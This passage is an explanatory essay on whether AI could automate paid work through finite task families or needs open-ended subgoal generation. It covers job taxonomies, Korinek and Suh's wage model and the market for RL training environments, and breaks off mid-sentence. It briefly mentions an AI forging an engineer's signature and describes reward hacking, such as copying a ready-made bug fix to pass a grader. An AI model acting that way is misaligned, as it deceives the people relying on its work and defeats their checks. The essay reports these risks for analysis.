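# Whether Paid Work Needs Open-Ended Subgoal Generation or a Finite Set of Task Families

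## What is the difference between task families and open-ended subgoals?

AI developers are trying to build systems that can do much of the varied work people are paid for. Such a system could succeed in two ways. It could master a long but finite set of task families, which are groups of tasks similar enough that one learned procedure, with ordinary adjustments, handles them all. Or it could generate open-ended subgoals whenever a job departs from what it has practised. These are useful intermediate goals that neither the designer nor the training data fixed in advance.

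The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew a closely related distinction in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). His "task-based approach" produces agents that do well at many tasks because developers have optimised them for each one. His "generalisation-based approach" produces agents that can take on a new task with little or no training on it, by generalising from earlier experience. A system can also fall between the two, with thousands of procedures and a modest ability to improvise when none quite fits. Much of the disagreement about AI and work is over how much improvisation the work requires.

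### A purchasing clerk on two days

When a purchasing clerk at a firm that makes pumps gets a request for 400 bearings, the clerk checks the stock, compares prices from a few suppliers, prepares a purchase order and sends it off. Preparing the order is a task, a unit of work with a recognisable result. Orders for gaskets or printer paper differ in their details, but the same procedure covers them, so they all belong to one task family. The OpenStax textbook section *What is the difference between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions?* calls decisions "programmed" when they recur and rules can guide them, as in ordering raw materials, and "nonprogrammed" when they are novel and need thought.

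Then the bearing supplier goes out of business three weeks before production starts, with the order undelivered. The clerk now has to find a substitute part, have engineering approve it and renegotiate the deadline with the assembly department. Each of these is a subgoal, a result that the clerk pursues because it helps to reach a further goal. For example, the clerk wants engineering's approval only because the firm will not fit a part without it. Choosing actions or subgoals because of what they lead to is called instrumental reasoning.

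An AI system doing this job would be an agent, meaning it acts in several steps and sees the result of each before choosing the next. It might email a second supplier, learn from the reply that the nearest equivalent bearing is two millimetres too narrow, and then decide whether to write to engineering or keep looking.

### Recall, recombination and search

There are at least three ways the clerk could have got the idea to email engineering, and the email would look the same in every case.

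The simplest way to arrive at subgoals is to recall them. Suppliers may have failed before, and the clerk may have learned to consult the list of approved substitutes, send engineering the form and warn assembly. The procedure already contains the subgoals. Jens Rasmussen, who studied the operators of industrial plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, called this kind of behaviour "rule-based" in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). A stored rule, learned from experience or from someone else's instructions, controls the sequence of actions. Rasmussen observed that very often the person never formulates the goal, because the situation itself triggers the rule. A clerk working this way could obtain the signature without thinking about what it is for.

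Recombination requires a little more. Suppose this clerk has never dealt with a failed supplier, but has often looked for new vendors, has sent engineering the paperwork for a changed drawing, and has postponed delivery dates. Dealing with the failed supplier then takes only familiar steps in a new order. Rasmussen attributed the flexibility of skilled people to a similar ability to compose a set of routines for the occasion from a large repertoire.

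Now suppose that no catalogue has a bearing of the right size. The clerk has to think about what the bearing does in the pump and why the available ones won't fit, and decides to ask the workshop for something new to the clerk, a metal sleeve that will make a narrower bearing fit. This is search, and it corresponds to what Rasmussen called "knowledge-based" behaviour, in which a person states the goal explicitly, considers different plans and tests each against the goal, either by trying it or by working through its effects in a mental model.

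Search of this kind can be narrow or general. *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*, a chapter in an open textbook, traces the use of subgoals in domain-general problem solving to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose computer model of the late 1950s and 1960s was called the General Problem Solver. *What's General-Purpose Search*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The process need not solve every conceivable problem. Gathering information and carrying out the plan are separate abilities that a good clerk also needs.

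The definition allows the clerk to start with the tightest constraint instead of generating hundreds of complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which would be hopelessly slow. johnswentworth uses the example of a trip to the grocery store. A busy person first finds a free slot in the calendar and chooses the shop later, because there are plenty of shops. Similarly, if production starts in three weeks, the clerk can consider only parts that will arrive by then and leave price until later. Each part of the plan then becomes a new goal for the same process. Given "Get a sleeve made by the 14th", for example, the process produces a smaller plan. This is why a search process that accepts many goals is so useful for producing subgoals, including ones that nobody anticipated.

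The boundaries between recall, recombination and search are not sharp, and a subgoal can move from one to another. One example is Soar, a program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom first built in 1982 to explore the requirements of general intelligence. Soar has rules that propose its next operation, and it applies an operation when the rules single one out. Otherwise it reaches an impasse, which according to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) may be a tie, a conflict, a rejection or a missing choice. Soar then works on resolving the impasse as a subgoal, and a mechanism called chunking turns the solution into a new rule. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) explains that this keeps the program from running into the same impasse again.

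The clerk who thought of the sleeve likewise has a procedure for next time. So whether a subgoal came from search or from recall depends on the worker's history, and watching one smooth performance will not settle it. (Soar's designers built chunking in deliberately. Whether a modern language model turns its own searches into habits is a separate matter.)

Moving from recall to search can be hard, even for experts. Rasmussen quoted testimony to Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One of them explained that the crew had been trying to determine which procedure to follow, but nobody had written one for what was happening. An AI system with many good procedures could fail in the same way, by applying the closest one without detecting that none of them fits the situation.

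### How a system might learn the clerk's job

Much of the training for a job like this would probably be reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which Barber and Denain wrote for the research group Epoch AI, describes each task as a prompt, which gives the model an objective, and a grader, usually automatic, which scores the attempt. The training environment is the simulated workplace or program in which the model works, and it consists of the actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects. Examples include working imitations of a spreadsheet program and a financial data terminal.

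For the clerk, developers might build a copy of the firm's ordering software, with an inbox where simulated suppliers reply. In one exercise, the model has to order 400 bearings, and the grader compares the finished order with a correct one. In another, the supplier goes out of business halfway through, and the grader checks only that an approved bearing arrives before production starts. The model has to come up with the steps in between. It could recall them, recombine steps it already knows, or search for them, and the score alone would not show which it did.

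Developers would also want to know whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another, which is called transfer. For example, practice with failed suppliers might also make the model better at rebooking stranded travellers. Without transfer, the travel desk and every other department would need their own training exercises.

### Three questions that run together

Arguments about whether AI can learn paid work "one task at a time" tend to mix up three questions:

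1. Can a finite list describe the work?
2. Can a finite set of learned procedures do the work?
3. Does training a system for the work produce general-purpose search anyway, whether or not the work needs it?

The clerk's job shows why a finite list may not be enough. *Procurement Clerks*, the entry for this job in the US government's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, lists eighteen tasks. The job is fairly repetitive, and 77% of the workers who answered the survey rated repeating the same tasks as extremely important. The listed tasks include preparing purchase orders and contacting suppliers "to resolve shortages, missed or late deliveries, and other problems", so the official description covers the clerk's work on the morning of the bankruptcy. But it gives only the result to be achieved, and the clerk still has to work out the steps, including what to do about the sleeve.

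The official list of tasks may just be too coarse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into much smaller "atomistic" tasks, and they argue that new jobs are only new combinations of old elements. Prompt engineering, for example, involves defining a desired output, writing something, reading the response and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed. This is a good argument that a finite list can describe even work that does not exist yet. It is weaker support for the idea that a finite set of procedures can do that work, because somebody still has to choose the combination. Korinek and Suh's own breakdown of teaching economics includes planning the overall task and keeping track of the plan, which shows that even a short, finite list can include planning.

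Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, recorded a real case similar to the imaginary clerk's while studying the accounting office of a large corporation (*Office Procedure as Practical Action*, 1983). The office's procedure for paying suppliers fits into seven steps. It starts with a purchase order, which a clerk matches with the invoice and the receiving record. The clerk audits the three documents, and they end up in a file behind a copy of the cheque. One day a past-due invoice arrived for two items out of an order of eight. The original purchase order was missing. The receiving record had all eight items marked as delivered and the files showed payment for only two others, but the vendor maintained that this invoice was the last.

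The clerk and her supervisor went through the folder of past payments and a pile of problem cases, and the clerk noticed that one paid invoice was only a page two. The tax on it was too large for the goods it showed, so a lost first page must have covered the four items still unaccounted for, which the office had already paid for. The supervisor told her to call the vendor and offer to pay the overdue invoice in return for page one. None of the procedure's seven steps includes checking the tax to infer a missing page. Suchman sees the smooth flow of the procedure as an outcome that office workers aim for, and their work as bringing it about.

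This was one episode, and Suchman presented it as suggestive. It shows that the procedure as described was not enough to do the job, but it is weaker evidence that no finite set of procedures would be enough. Lost paperwork is common in accounting, and bookkeepers check totals against their parts all the time, so an experienced clerk might have got to page one by recombining familiar steps. The disagreement is about how often a job involves a problem that a much larger stock of procedures, freely recombined, could not handle.

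Training may not produce the kind of system that developers want or the work requires. Developers who wanted only procedures might get a planner, because, as johnswentworth argues, training on varied problems tends to favour one compact general method over many specialised ones. Conversely, purchasing might require search, but a model trained on it might learn only a large number of habits.

### Why the answer matters

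For economics, the difference affects what machines can take over, and when. If systems learn work one task family at a time, automation spreads as developers reach each family, and the rare and awkward ones are probably automated last. A system that finds its own subgoals could move into many jobs without separate preparation for each. In Korinek and Suh's model, the effect on wages can depend on how complex the remaining work is. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines perform everything below a threshold that rises over time. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, the threshold eventually passes it, automation is complete and wages collapse. If there is no limit, and enough of the work is highly complex, wages may rise forever. Their limit concerns how hard tasks are, not how many kinds there are, so a finite list of task families could still include one that machines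 cannot manage for a very long time.

The distinction matters for safety because it affects what kind of reasoning developers have to cultivate. A system that can think of asking the workshop for a sleeve may also be able to think of forging the engineer's signature. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) gave three reasons why people might build AI systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand their own strategic position: such systems might be especially useful, the available techniques might push developers towards them, or planning might emerge as a by-product in a system meant for something else. Carlsmith gave usefulness the most weight, and wrote that it would be a substantial comfort to learn that some of the tasks people want AI to do don't specially require such systems. If learned procedures are enough for most paid work, that provides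 some of this comfort. How much depends on whether planning emerges anyway, because a firm that tried to automate its purchasing department with only learned procedures could still end up with a system that plans.

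## Is the list of tasks people are paid for finite?

A developer who wanted to automate work one task family at a time would need a list of the work. The best-known one is O*NET, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which describes occupations by their tasks, activities and skills. Its list of tasks is finite, but how far that shows that paid work is finite depends on how its compilers made the list and how much work each entry covers.

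### From occupations to tasks, and across to shared activities

The database's current taxonomy, which dates from 2019, has 1,016 occupational titles, and the staff collect full data on 923 of them. Most of the others are military jobs or residual categories such as "Financial Clerks, All Other".

Each of the 923 occupations has its own task statements, which are single sentences that start with a verb. There are about 19,000 statements, or roughly twenty per occupation. To keep them current, the O*NET programme surveys a sample of workers at a sample of businesses, asking whether each task is part of their job, how important it is and how often they do it. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. All other tasks are "supplemental". Workers can also write in tasks that the questionnaire missed, and the programme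 publishes some of these as "emerging tasks".

Analysts write the statements separately for each occupation, so similar work is worded in many ways. They therefore also link the statements to about 2,000 "detailed work activities", which occupations can share. These fit into 332 "intermediate" activities, which fit into 41 "generalized" ones.

Korinek and Suh break down the entry for economists, which serves as an example here. The government classifies economists as social scientists, within a large group of scientific occupations. One of an economist's top five tasks is "Teach theories, principles, and methods of economics". This task falls under a detailed activity, instructing college students in the social sciences or humanities, which economists share with historians and sociologists. That activity falls under the intermediate activity of teaching academic or vocational subjects, which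 in turn falls under the generalized activity "Training and Teaching Others". This last category is so broad that every occupation has a score for it, including purchasing clerks.

The same statement can also be broken down into what Korinek and Suh call atomistic tasks, which are much more detailed than the tasks O*NET lists. A lecturer has to recall the theories, put them in some order, prepare slides, speak with suitable feeling, understand and answer students' questions, and write, hand out and grade problem sets. A good lecturer also guesses from students' faces how much they have understood and changes the course accordingly.

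Researchers group tasks at whichever level of detail suits them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts people's use of the chatbot for work, in nearly 100 countries, into 165 intermediate activities, which include preparing instructional materials and analysing business data. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) groups the task statements into just 18 activities, to provide a vocabulary for describing tests of AI agents. The researchers used a clustering algorithm and reviewed the results by hand. Their activities include analysis, which turns evidence into supported conclusions, and record-keeping, which means establishing, updating or retrieving official records.

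### What a task statement leaves out

Hua and colleagues knew that a label like "analysis" conveys little about a task. Someone who compiles a table of figures from a stack of reports might be finishing an analysis or checking somebody else's during an audit. Evaluating a grant is a different job if the evaluator has to search the whole archive for the relevant documents than if a colleague has already collected them. It changes again if the writer is an assistant drafting for the person who will decide. The work also has to be usable by somebody else as well as correct, and a reviewer can't check even an accurate figure if it comes without its source.

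They solved this by keeping the labels coarse and recording the rest separately. Next to the activity, a test's designers describe the setting (the materials, tools, role and point in the workflow where the work starts), the product that the next person needs, and the part of that product the score covers. This seems a sensible way to describe tests. But when the list shrank to 18 items, the variety of work moved into the descriptions of settings and products, which have no fixed list of possible answers.

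The official database also groups exceptions under general phrases. In the clerk's entry, "other problems" has to cover a port strike, a forged safety certificate or a supplier who has shipped the wrong alloy. A task counts as core only if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant, so an emergency that only a tenth of clerks ever face cannot qualify, however much money depends on it.

The statements also describe tasks that somebody has already decided need doing. "Conduct research on economic issues" does not include choosing the issue. Before a clerk prepares a purchase order for 400 bearings, someone has to decide that the firm needs that many, which supplier to use, and when to buy. Someone may also have to decide what kind of problem it is. Hua and colleagues draw on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued that occupations compete for jurisdiction over problems, and that the same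 matter becomes a different task depending on which occupation takes it up. If a supplier keeps delivering late, purchasing might look for a new supplier, the lawyers might read the contract, and engineering might redesign the pump to use a more common part.

Some of what employers pay for may not be a task. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), an analysis of 921 American occupations, points out that AI could become able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, for instance because customers want to deal with a human or because an institution needs a human to be accountable. Being accountable produces no recognisable result that a worker could hand in. People might therefore keep jobs that machines can do, but this gives no reason to think that the machines would need open-ended subgoals.

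### Rules that nobody can write down

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer, and "nonroutine" if people don't understand the rules well enough to put them into code. This distinction resembles the one between learned procedures and improvisation, but it isn't the same. It also has little to do with monotony. Their examples of routine work include record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly, while their nonroutine examples include truck driving, cleaning buildings, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing people.

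Autor, Levy and Murnane scored occupations using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor, and followed American employment from 1960 to 1998. Where computers spread, people did less routine work and more nonroutine work that involved thinking or dealing with others. Their model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the part it accounted for came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name, so counting occupations can miss changes in the kinds of work people do.

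But "routine" in this sense describes tasks for which programmers of the time could write out the rules. A task family needs only one learned procedure, which a system can learn from examples even if nobody could write it down. AI systems now drive taxis and draft contracts without anyone having written out the rules for either. So a task can be nonroutine by the 2003 definition and still belong to a task family.

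The rules are so hard to write because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others and be unable to explain how. Autor later named this "Polanyi's paradox" and described machine learning as one way around it, since a program that infers the rule from examples does not need anyone to state it.

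Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge shows that work can't be reduced to written procedures. People sometimes cite it as if it showed that work can't be reduced to procedures at all. A buyer who senses that a quotation is too cheap may be applying a single well-practised habit of recognition. But tacit knowledge does make procedures hard to count. If experts cannot state what they do, nobody can tell from a task statement whether the task involves one learned procedure or two hundred.

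### Simon on ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, listed the requirements for a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). There must be a definite test for whether a proposed solution is right, and a mechanical way to apply it. The problem solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the permitted moves and any knowledge it might acquire along the way. If the problem involves the outside world, the representation must correctly predict what the moves will do. All of this must take a practical amount of computation. A problem is ill-structured if it fails at least one of these requirements.

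By this standard, almost every real problem is ill-structured. Simon doubted that even chess was well-structured, because no player can search the whole game, and each move presents a new and smaller problem that the player has to set up. He said there are hardly any well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised for a problem solver.

Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client's wishes are vague, no test identifies the right house, and nobody could list in advance all the materials and arrangements that might matter. The architect starts from a few overall features. Thinking about the heating brings to mind the usual kinds of heating system and what each requires, and choosing one may bring up a constraint on the walls that the architect had not considered. At any given moment the architect is working on a small, fairly well-structured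 problem, but the overall design is ill-structured and changes as new requirements emerge from memory, the client and the half-finished drawings.

Both sides can use Simon's argument. It supports finite task families by suggesting that there is no special faculty for ill-structured problems. A large memory, and a way of retrieving the right piece of it at the right time, might turn the design of a house into a long series of familiar problems, and Simon thought that existing kinds of AI program could in principle do this. But something has to notice that the heating affects the walls and make those effects the next problem. Simon gave that job to the problem solver, whereas task statements start from a problem that somebody has already formalised. Whether the architect's subgoals are open-ended depends on whether memory always contains a suitable one, and Simon's theoretical argument includes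 no measurement of how often it does.

### Finite lists come cheap

Any list of tasks is finite if its entries are coarse enough, so its finiteness proves little. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* had more than 12,000 occupations, while O*NET describes a similar economy with about a thousand. The Census Bureau's index for coding people's jobs has around 30,000 titles. Activities can be grouped into 2,000, 332, 41 or 18 categories, or even into one, "Do what the employer needs". Residual categories such as "Financial Clerks, All Other" ensure that every job fits somewhere in the classification.

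Very fine lists have a similar weakness because they don't show how many different jobs the tasks can form or how to do a new one. Korinek and Suh may be right that every new job recombines old atomistic tasks, but every English book also recombines the same 26 letters, and knowing the letters isn't enough to write a new book.

A finite list would be informative if each entry covered only tasks that a single learned procedure could handle with ordinary adjustments. Nobody has such a list. Compiling one would require testing the entries against workers or machines, but all the lists so far come from sorting descriptions by similarity. For example, "Teach academic or vocational subjects" reasonably covers both a lecture on monetary policy and a lesson in welding, but few people could give both.

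The coarse lists are still useful. There are about nine task statements for every detailed work activity, which suggests that much work recurs across occupations. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, also found overlap in how people use ChatGPT. In its sample, 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. The share was 43.5% among messages about occupation-specific tasks, which implies that only about 39% of the work messages concerned such tasks. Workers in many other jobs took on marketing and engineering tasks, while people in design, sales and human resources were more likely to take on a variety of tasks from other occupations.

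This supports the case for task families a little, since a procedure is much more worth learning if many occupations need it. The evidence is limited because people choose what to ask a chatbot, and they may ask about the parts of their work that resemble everyone else's but not the unusual parts.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The growth of a task list can be informative even if its length is arbitrary. If the people compiling it keep to roughly the same level of detail and still have to add entries decade after decade, the work itself is probably changing.

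The fullest evidence comes from Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*. When the Census Bureau asks Americans what they do, people answer in their own words, and the Bureau's coders look up the answers in an alphabetical index of job titles. The Bureau adds titles to the index as new ones turn up. Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018 and extracted the additions, which include mental-health counsellor, wind turbine technician and cybersecurity analyst. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in job titles that had not existed in 1940. (The census has no headcount for each small title, so the estimate rests on the proportion of new titles within larger occupations.)

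They also matched the titles with patents. New titles appeared faster in occupations where inventions complemented what the workers produced, and more slowly where inventions automated the workers' tasks. Between 1940 and 1980 most of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since 1980 more of it has been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

The 60 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret, because a job title can be new when its tasks are not. "Sommelier" entered the index only recently, but people were recommending wine to diners long before that. Specialisation also produces titles, because counsellors get a new one when enough of them concentrate on one kind of client. A wind turbine technician does need procedures that no one had in 1940, but climbing, reading a circuit diagram and replacing a worn bearing were already familiar. So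 the study is good evidence that a list of paid work, at the level of detail people use, goes out of date. A system limited to the task families of 1940 would be missing a lot by now, although retraining it every few years might have kept it current.

An index of job titles would also miss changes in tasks when the title stays the same, which Autor, Levy and Murnane found had happened in the decades before 1998. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) raises the possibility that this is happening now. Some of the tasks that people borrow from other occupations become a regular part of how they use AI, and if these turn into regular responsibilities, jobs could broaden without a change in title.

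### New combinations in freelance work

Postings on freelance marketplaces offer a closer view, because each describes one project instead of a whole career. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and the marketplace Upwork published a study of these postings, *Work at the Frontier*, which has the same main title as Chin and Richmond's report. The study found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and were combining tasks in new ways.

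The projects were also bigger. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), a news site's account of the study, AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month, but the hourly rates offered were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts with recorded work, the AI-related ones took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The data run to April 2026. These are associations, so they don't show that adding AI to a project makes it larger.

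If clients were packing more tasks into each project, that would explain the similar hourly rates and much longer hours, but so would the simpler possibility that clients who want AI happen to have large projects. Makhana Mornings gives an invented example of an "AI project" whose brief might ask for a prototype, a connection to the client's existing system, testing and documentation. Each of these is a familiar kind of work, but having to make them fit together could be new. For instance, the prototype might have to produce data in a form that the client's fifteen-year-old database accepts.

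That makes the freelance study a good illustration of recombination but weaker evidence for anything beyond it, because a new combination of tasks is not yet a new subgoal. Still, the number of combinations grows very quickly. The 332 activities form about 55,000 pairs and about 6 million sets of three, without counting differences in the order of the steps or the setting. No developer could prepare for each of these separately, so a system would have to combine procedures by itself or leave that to the freelancer.

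### A model with a rising frontier

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* focuses on how hard tasks get rather than how many there are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task humans can. The model orders all atomistic tasks by complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs. This order can be very different from how hard people find the tasks. Adding two numbers takes a computer a single operation, though a human brain may use the equivalent of billions. Walking across rough ground feels easy to people but requires a lot of computation.

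Write $i$ for a task's complexity and $\Phi(i)$ for the share of tasks that are no more complex than $i$. The economy combines the amounts $y(i)$ of all the tasks into total output $Y$:

$$Y = A\left(\int y(i)^{\rho}\,d\Phi(i)\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$A$ is the general level of technology, and $\rho$ is $1 - 1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh generally take $\sigma$ to be below 1, so tasks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a pump factory with ten times as many purchase orders but no one to assemble pumps produces little.

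Automation enters through a frontier, $I$. Below it, capital $k(i)$ (here, machines) and labour $\ell(i)$ can both do the task. Above it, only labour can:

$$y(i) = \begin{cases} k(i) + \ell(i) & \text{if } i < I \\ \ell(i) & \text{if } i \ge I \end{cases}$$

The frontier is assumed to rise exponentially, as in Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips double in performance about every two years.

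Now let the economy have $K$ units of capital and $L$ units of labour. While the frontier is low, machines do all the tasks below it and people do all the tasks above it. Each automated task gets $K/\Phi(I)$ units of capital, and each of the others gets $L/(1-\Phi(I))$ units of labour. The wage $w$, compared with the return on a unit of capital $R$, depends on which of these is scarcer:

$$\frac{w}{R} = \left[\frac{K/\Phi(I)}{L/(1-\Phi(I))}\right]^{1/\sigma}$$

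As the frontier rises, the same machines spread over more tasks and the same people crowd into fewer. When $\Phi(I)$ reaches $K/(K+L)$, a person's work is worth no more than a machine's. After that, some people go back to doing tasks that machines can also do, and the wage equals the return on capital.

For example, suppose there are three units of capital and one of labour, with $A = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

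| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable as machines take over the others. The wage peaks when half the tasks are automated. When 75% are automated, the wage is back where it started, even though output is four times as high and a quarter of the tasks still need people. So wages depend on how many people are available to do the remaining tasks, and a long list of those tasks is not enough to keep wages up.

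### Two kinds of tail

The example holds capital fixed, but people would build more machines. With nine units of capital instead of three, the collapse would come at 90% automation. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages stay above the return on capital only if the economy has more than $\Phi(I)/(1-\Phi(I))$ units of capital for each unit of labour. The threshold is 99 units when machines can do 99% of tasks, and 999 when they can do 99.9%.

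Whether wages keep rising or eventually collapse depends on how the most complex tasks are distributed. Suppose complexity has no upper limit and the tail of very complex tasks is thick, as in a Pareto distribution, where the share of tasks above a given complexity falls only as a power of that complexity. An exponentially rising automation frontier then removes a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Capital can grow fast enough to keep ahead, and wages can rise forever. If the tail has no end but thins out too quickly, the share of remaining tasks shrinks faster than capital can grow, and wages eventually collapse even though some tasks always remain.

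If task complexity is bounded, automation reaches the most complex task in finite time, no share of tasks remains for people, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh take this case seriously because human brains have finite computing capacity, which should also limit the tasks humans can do. But society could reserve some jobs for people even if machines could easily do them. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing.

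*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives a simpler account of what happens if the list is finite and machines learn to do all of it. In the industrial age, output came from capital and labour, $Y = A\,F(K, L)$. Machines were easy to multiply and workers were not, so labour was the bottleneck and its average return rose about twentyfold. Once machines $M$ can do everything that workers do, output becomes $Y = A\,F(K, L+M)$. Because $M$ can grow without limit, labour loses the scarcity that had made it valuable.

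Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", complexity has a thick, endless tail. Full automation never arrives, and output and wages grow at about the pace that rich countries have seen over the past century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, complexity is bounded and full automation takes 20 years.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, it takes five years. Growth in the AGI scenarios, especially this one, is around ten times as fast as under business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.
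- In the last scenario, a burst of automation hits soon, perhaps in office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, and then recover after enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

The periods of five and 20 years come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI might be five to 20 years away. The paper sets its task distributions to match, so the periods are assumptions of the model, not results. The model shows what would happen to wages on the way to AGI.

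### Hard tasks and new tasks

Complexity in this model measures how much computation a task takes, not how different tasks are from each other. Two tasks that take the same amount sit at the same point on the line, however little they have in common.

Multiplication has unlimited complexity but almost no variety. Longer numbers take more computation, but the same procedure taught in school works for all of them. Much of the purchasing clerk's improvised work is varied but not complex. Thinking of a metal sleeve for a bearing that is too narrow takes a few seconds and probably little computation. The next problem might be a customs form in the wrong language, and the one after that a supplier who will only deal with the firm's previous owner. A job could keep producing new problems like these indefinitely without them getting harder.

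Strictly speaking, a limit on computation makes the number of distinct tasks finite, just as the number of possible emails under 500 words is finite. But nobody could train a system on every task one by one, so the supply is endless for practical purposes. New tasks can therefore keep appearing even if their complexity is bounded, and full automation in Korinek and Suh's sense would require machines to handle them.

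In the model, once the frontier passes a given level of complexity, machines can do every task below it without any further effort, including tasks no one has thought of yet. This simplification is reasonable for studying wages, but it assumes that enough computing power lets machines handle unfamiliar work. If machines instead learned one task family at a time, there would be gaps below the frontier. People could keep doing a rare, simple task for years after machines had taken over much more complex ones, because no developer had found it worth paying to train a machine to do it.

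## Can AI be trained for work one task family at a time?

AI developers already pay to train models for fairly narrow kinds of work, and an industry now sells them training environments. Shao (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, described one supplier, Halluminate, which makes environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four leading American AI companies are customers. In one of its exercises, an agent has to mark up changes to a contract during the purchase of a company, using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions without altering clauses that should stay the same.

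The exercise comes from a set of 88 that covers the whole process of investigating a company before buying it. According to Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services*, professionals who work on such deals wrote and reviewed the problems. The agent works on a simulated desktop, sometimes for hundreds of steps, and a mixture of AI agents and simpler automatic checks scores the result. When Halluminate tested seven leading models in August 2026, the best averaged 51%. Halluminate looks for weaknesses like these and builds training environments to address them.

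Other suppliers cover other kinds of work. Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, in areas such as customer support, accounting and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). It scores both the result and how the agent reached it, so an agent can't do well by breaking the firm's rules. Alterra Labs does something similar for medicine, according to Shao (2026), in *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*.

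### What an environment costs

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments. A working copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A developer buys each copy once and can reuse it for later models. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the business, heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of exercises, which the industry calls "tasks". Each exercise costs another $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for difficult software engineering. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much.

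Training a model on an exercise can cost more in computing than the exercise itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that a model attempts each exercise 64 times and produces 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the exercise in five training runs. They concluded that developers should pay more for good exercises, because a bad one wastes all this computing. Their company, Mechanize, sells exercises, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the 500,000 tokens were a forecast. But the argument is sound if the computing costs that much.

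Good exercises are hard to make. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Exercises also have to be the right difficulty, because the usual training methods compare several attempts at the same exercise, and a model learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed. Interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested discarding an exercise once the rate reached about 70%. Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. So some of the money pays for harder versions of work that models can already partly do, not for new task families.

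Spending on environments is large, though small next to spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Stanciuc reports that the supplier micro1 said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data for building environments.

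### How much work would a long list cover?

Nobody has a proper list of task families, so any estimate of how far this approach could go is only an illustration. Suppose that paid work consists of a million families, and rank them from the most valuable to the least. Suppose also that value falls as 1/rank, so that the second family is worth half as much as the first, and the thousandth is worth a thousandth as much. If developers train a system on the top $n$ of $N$ families, the share of the total value they cover is

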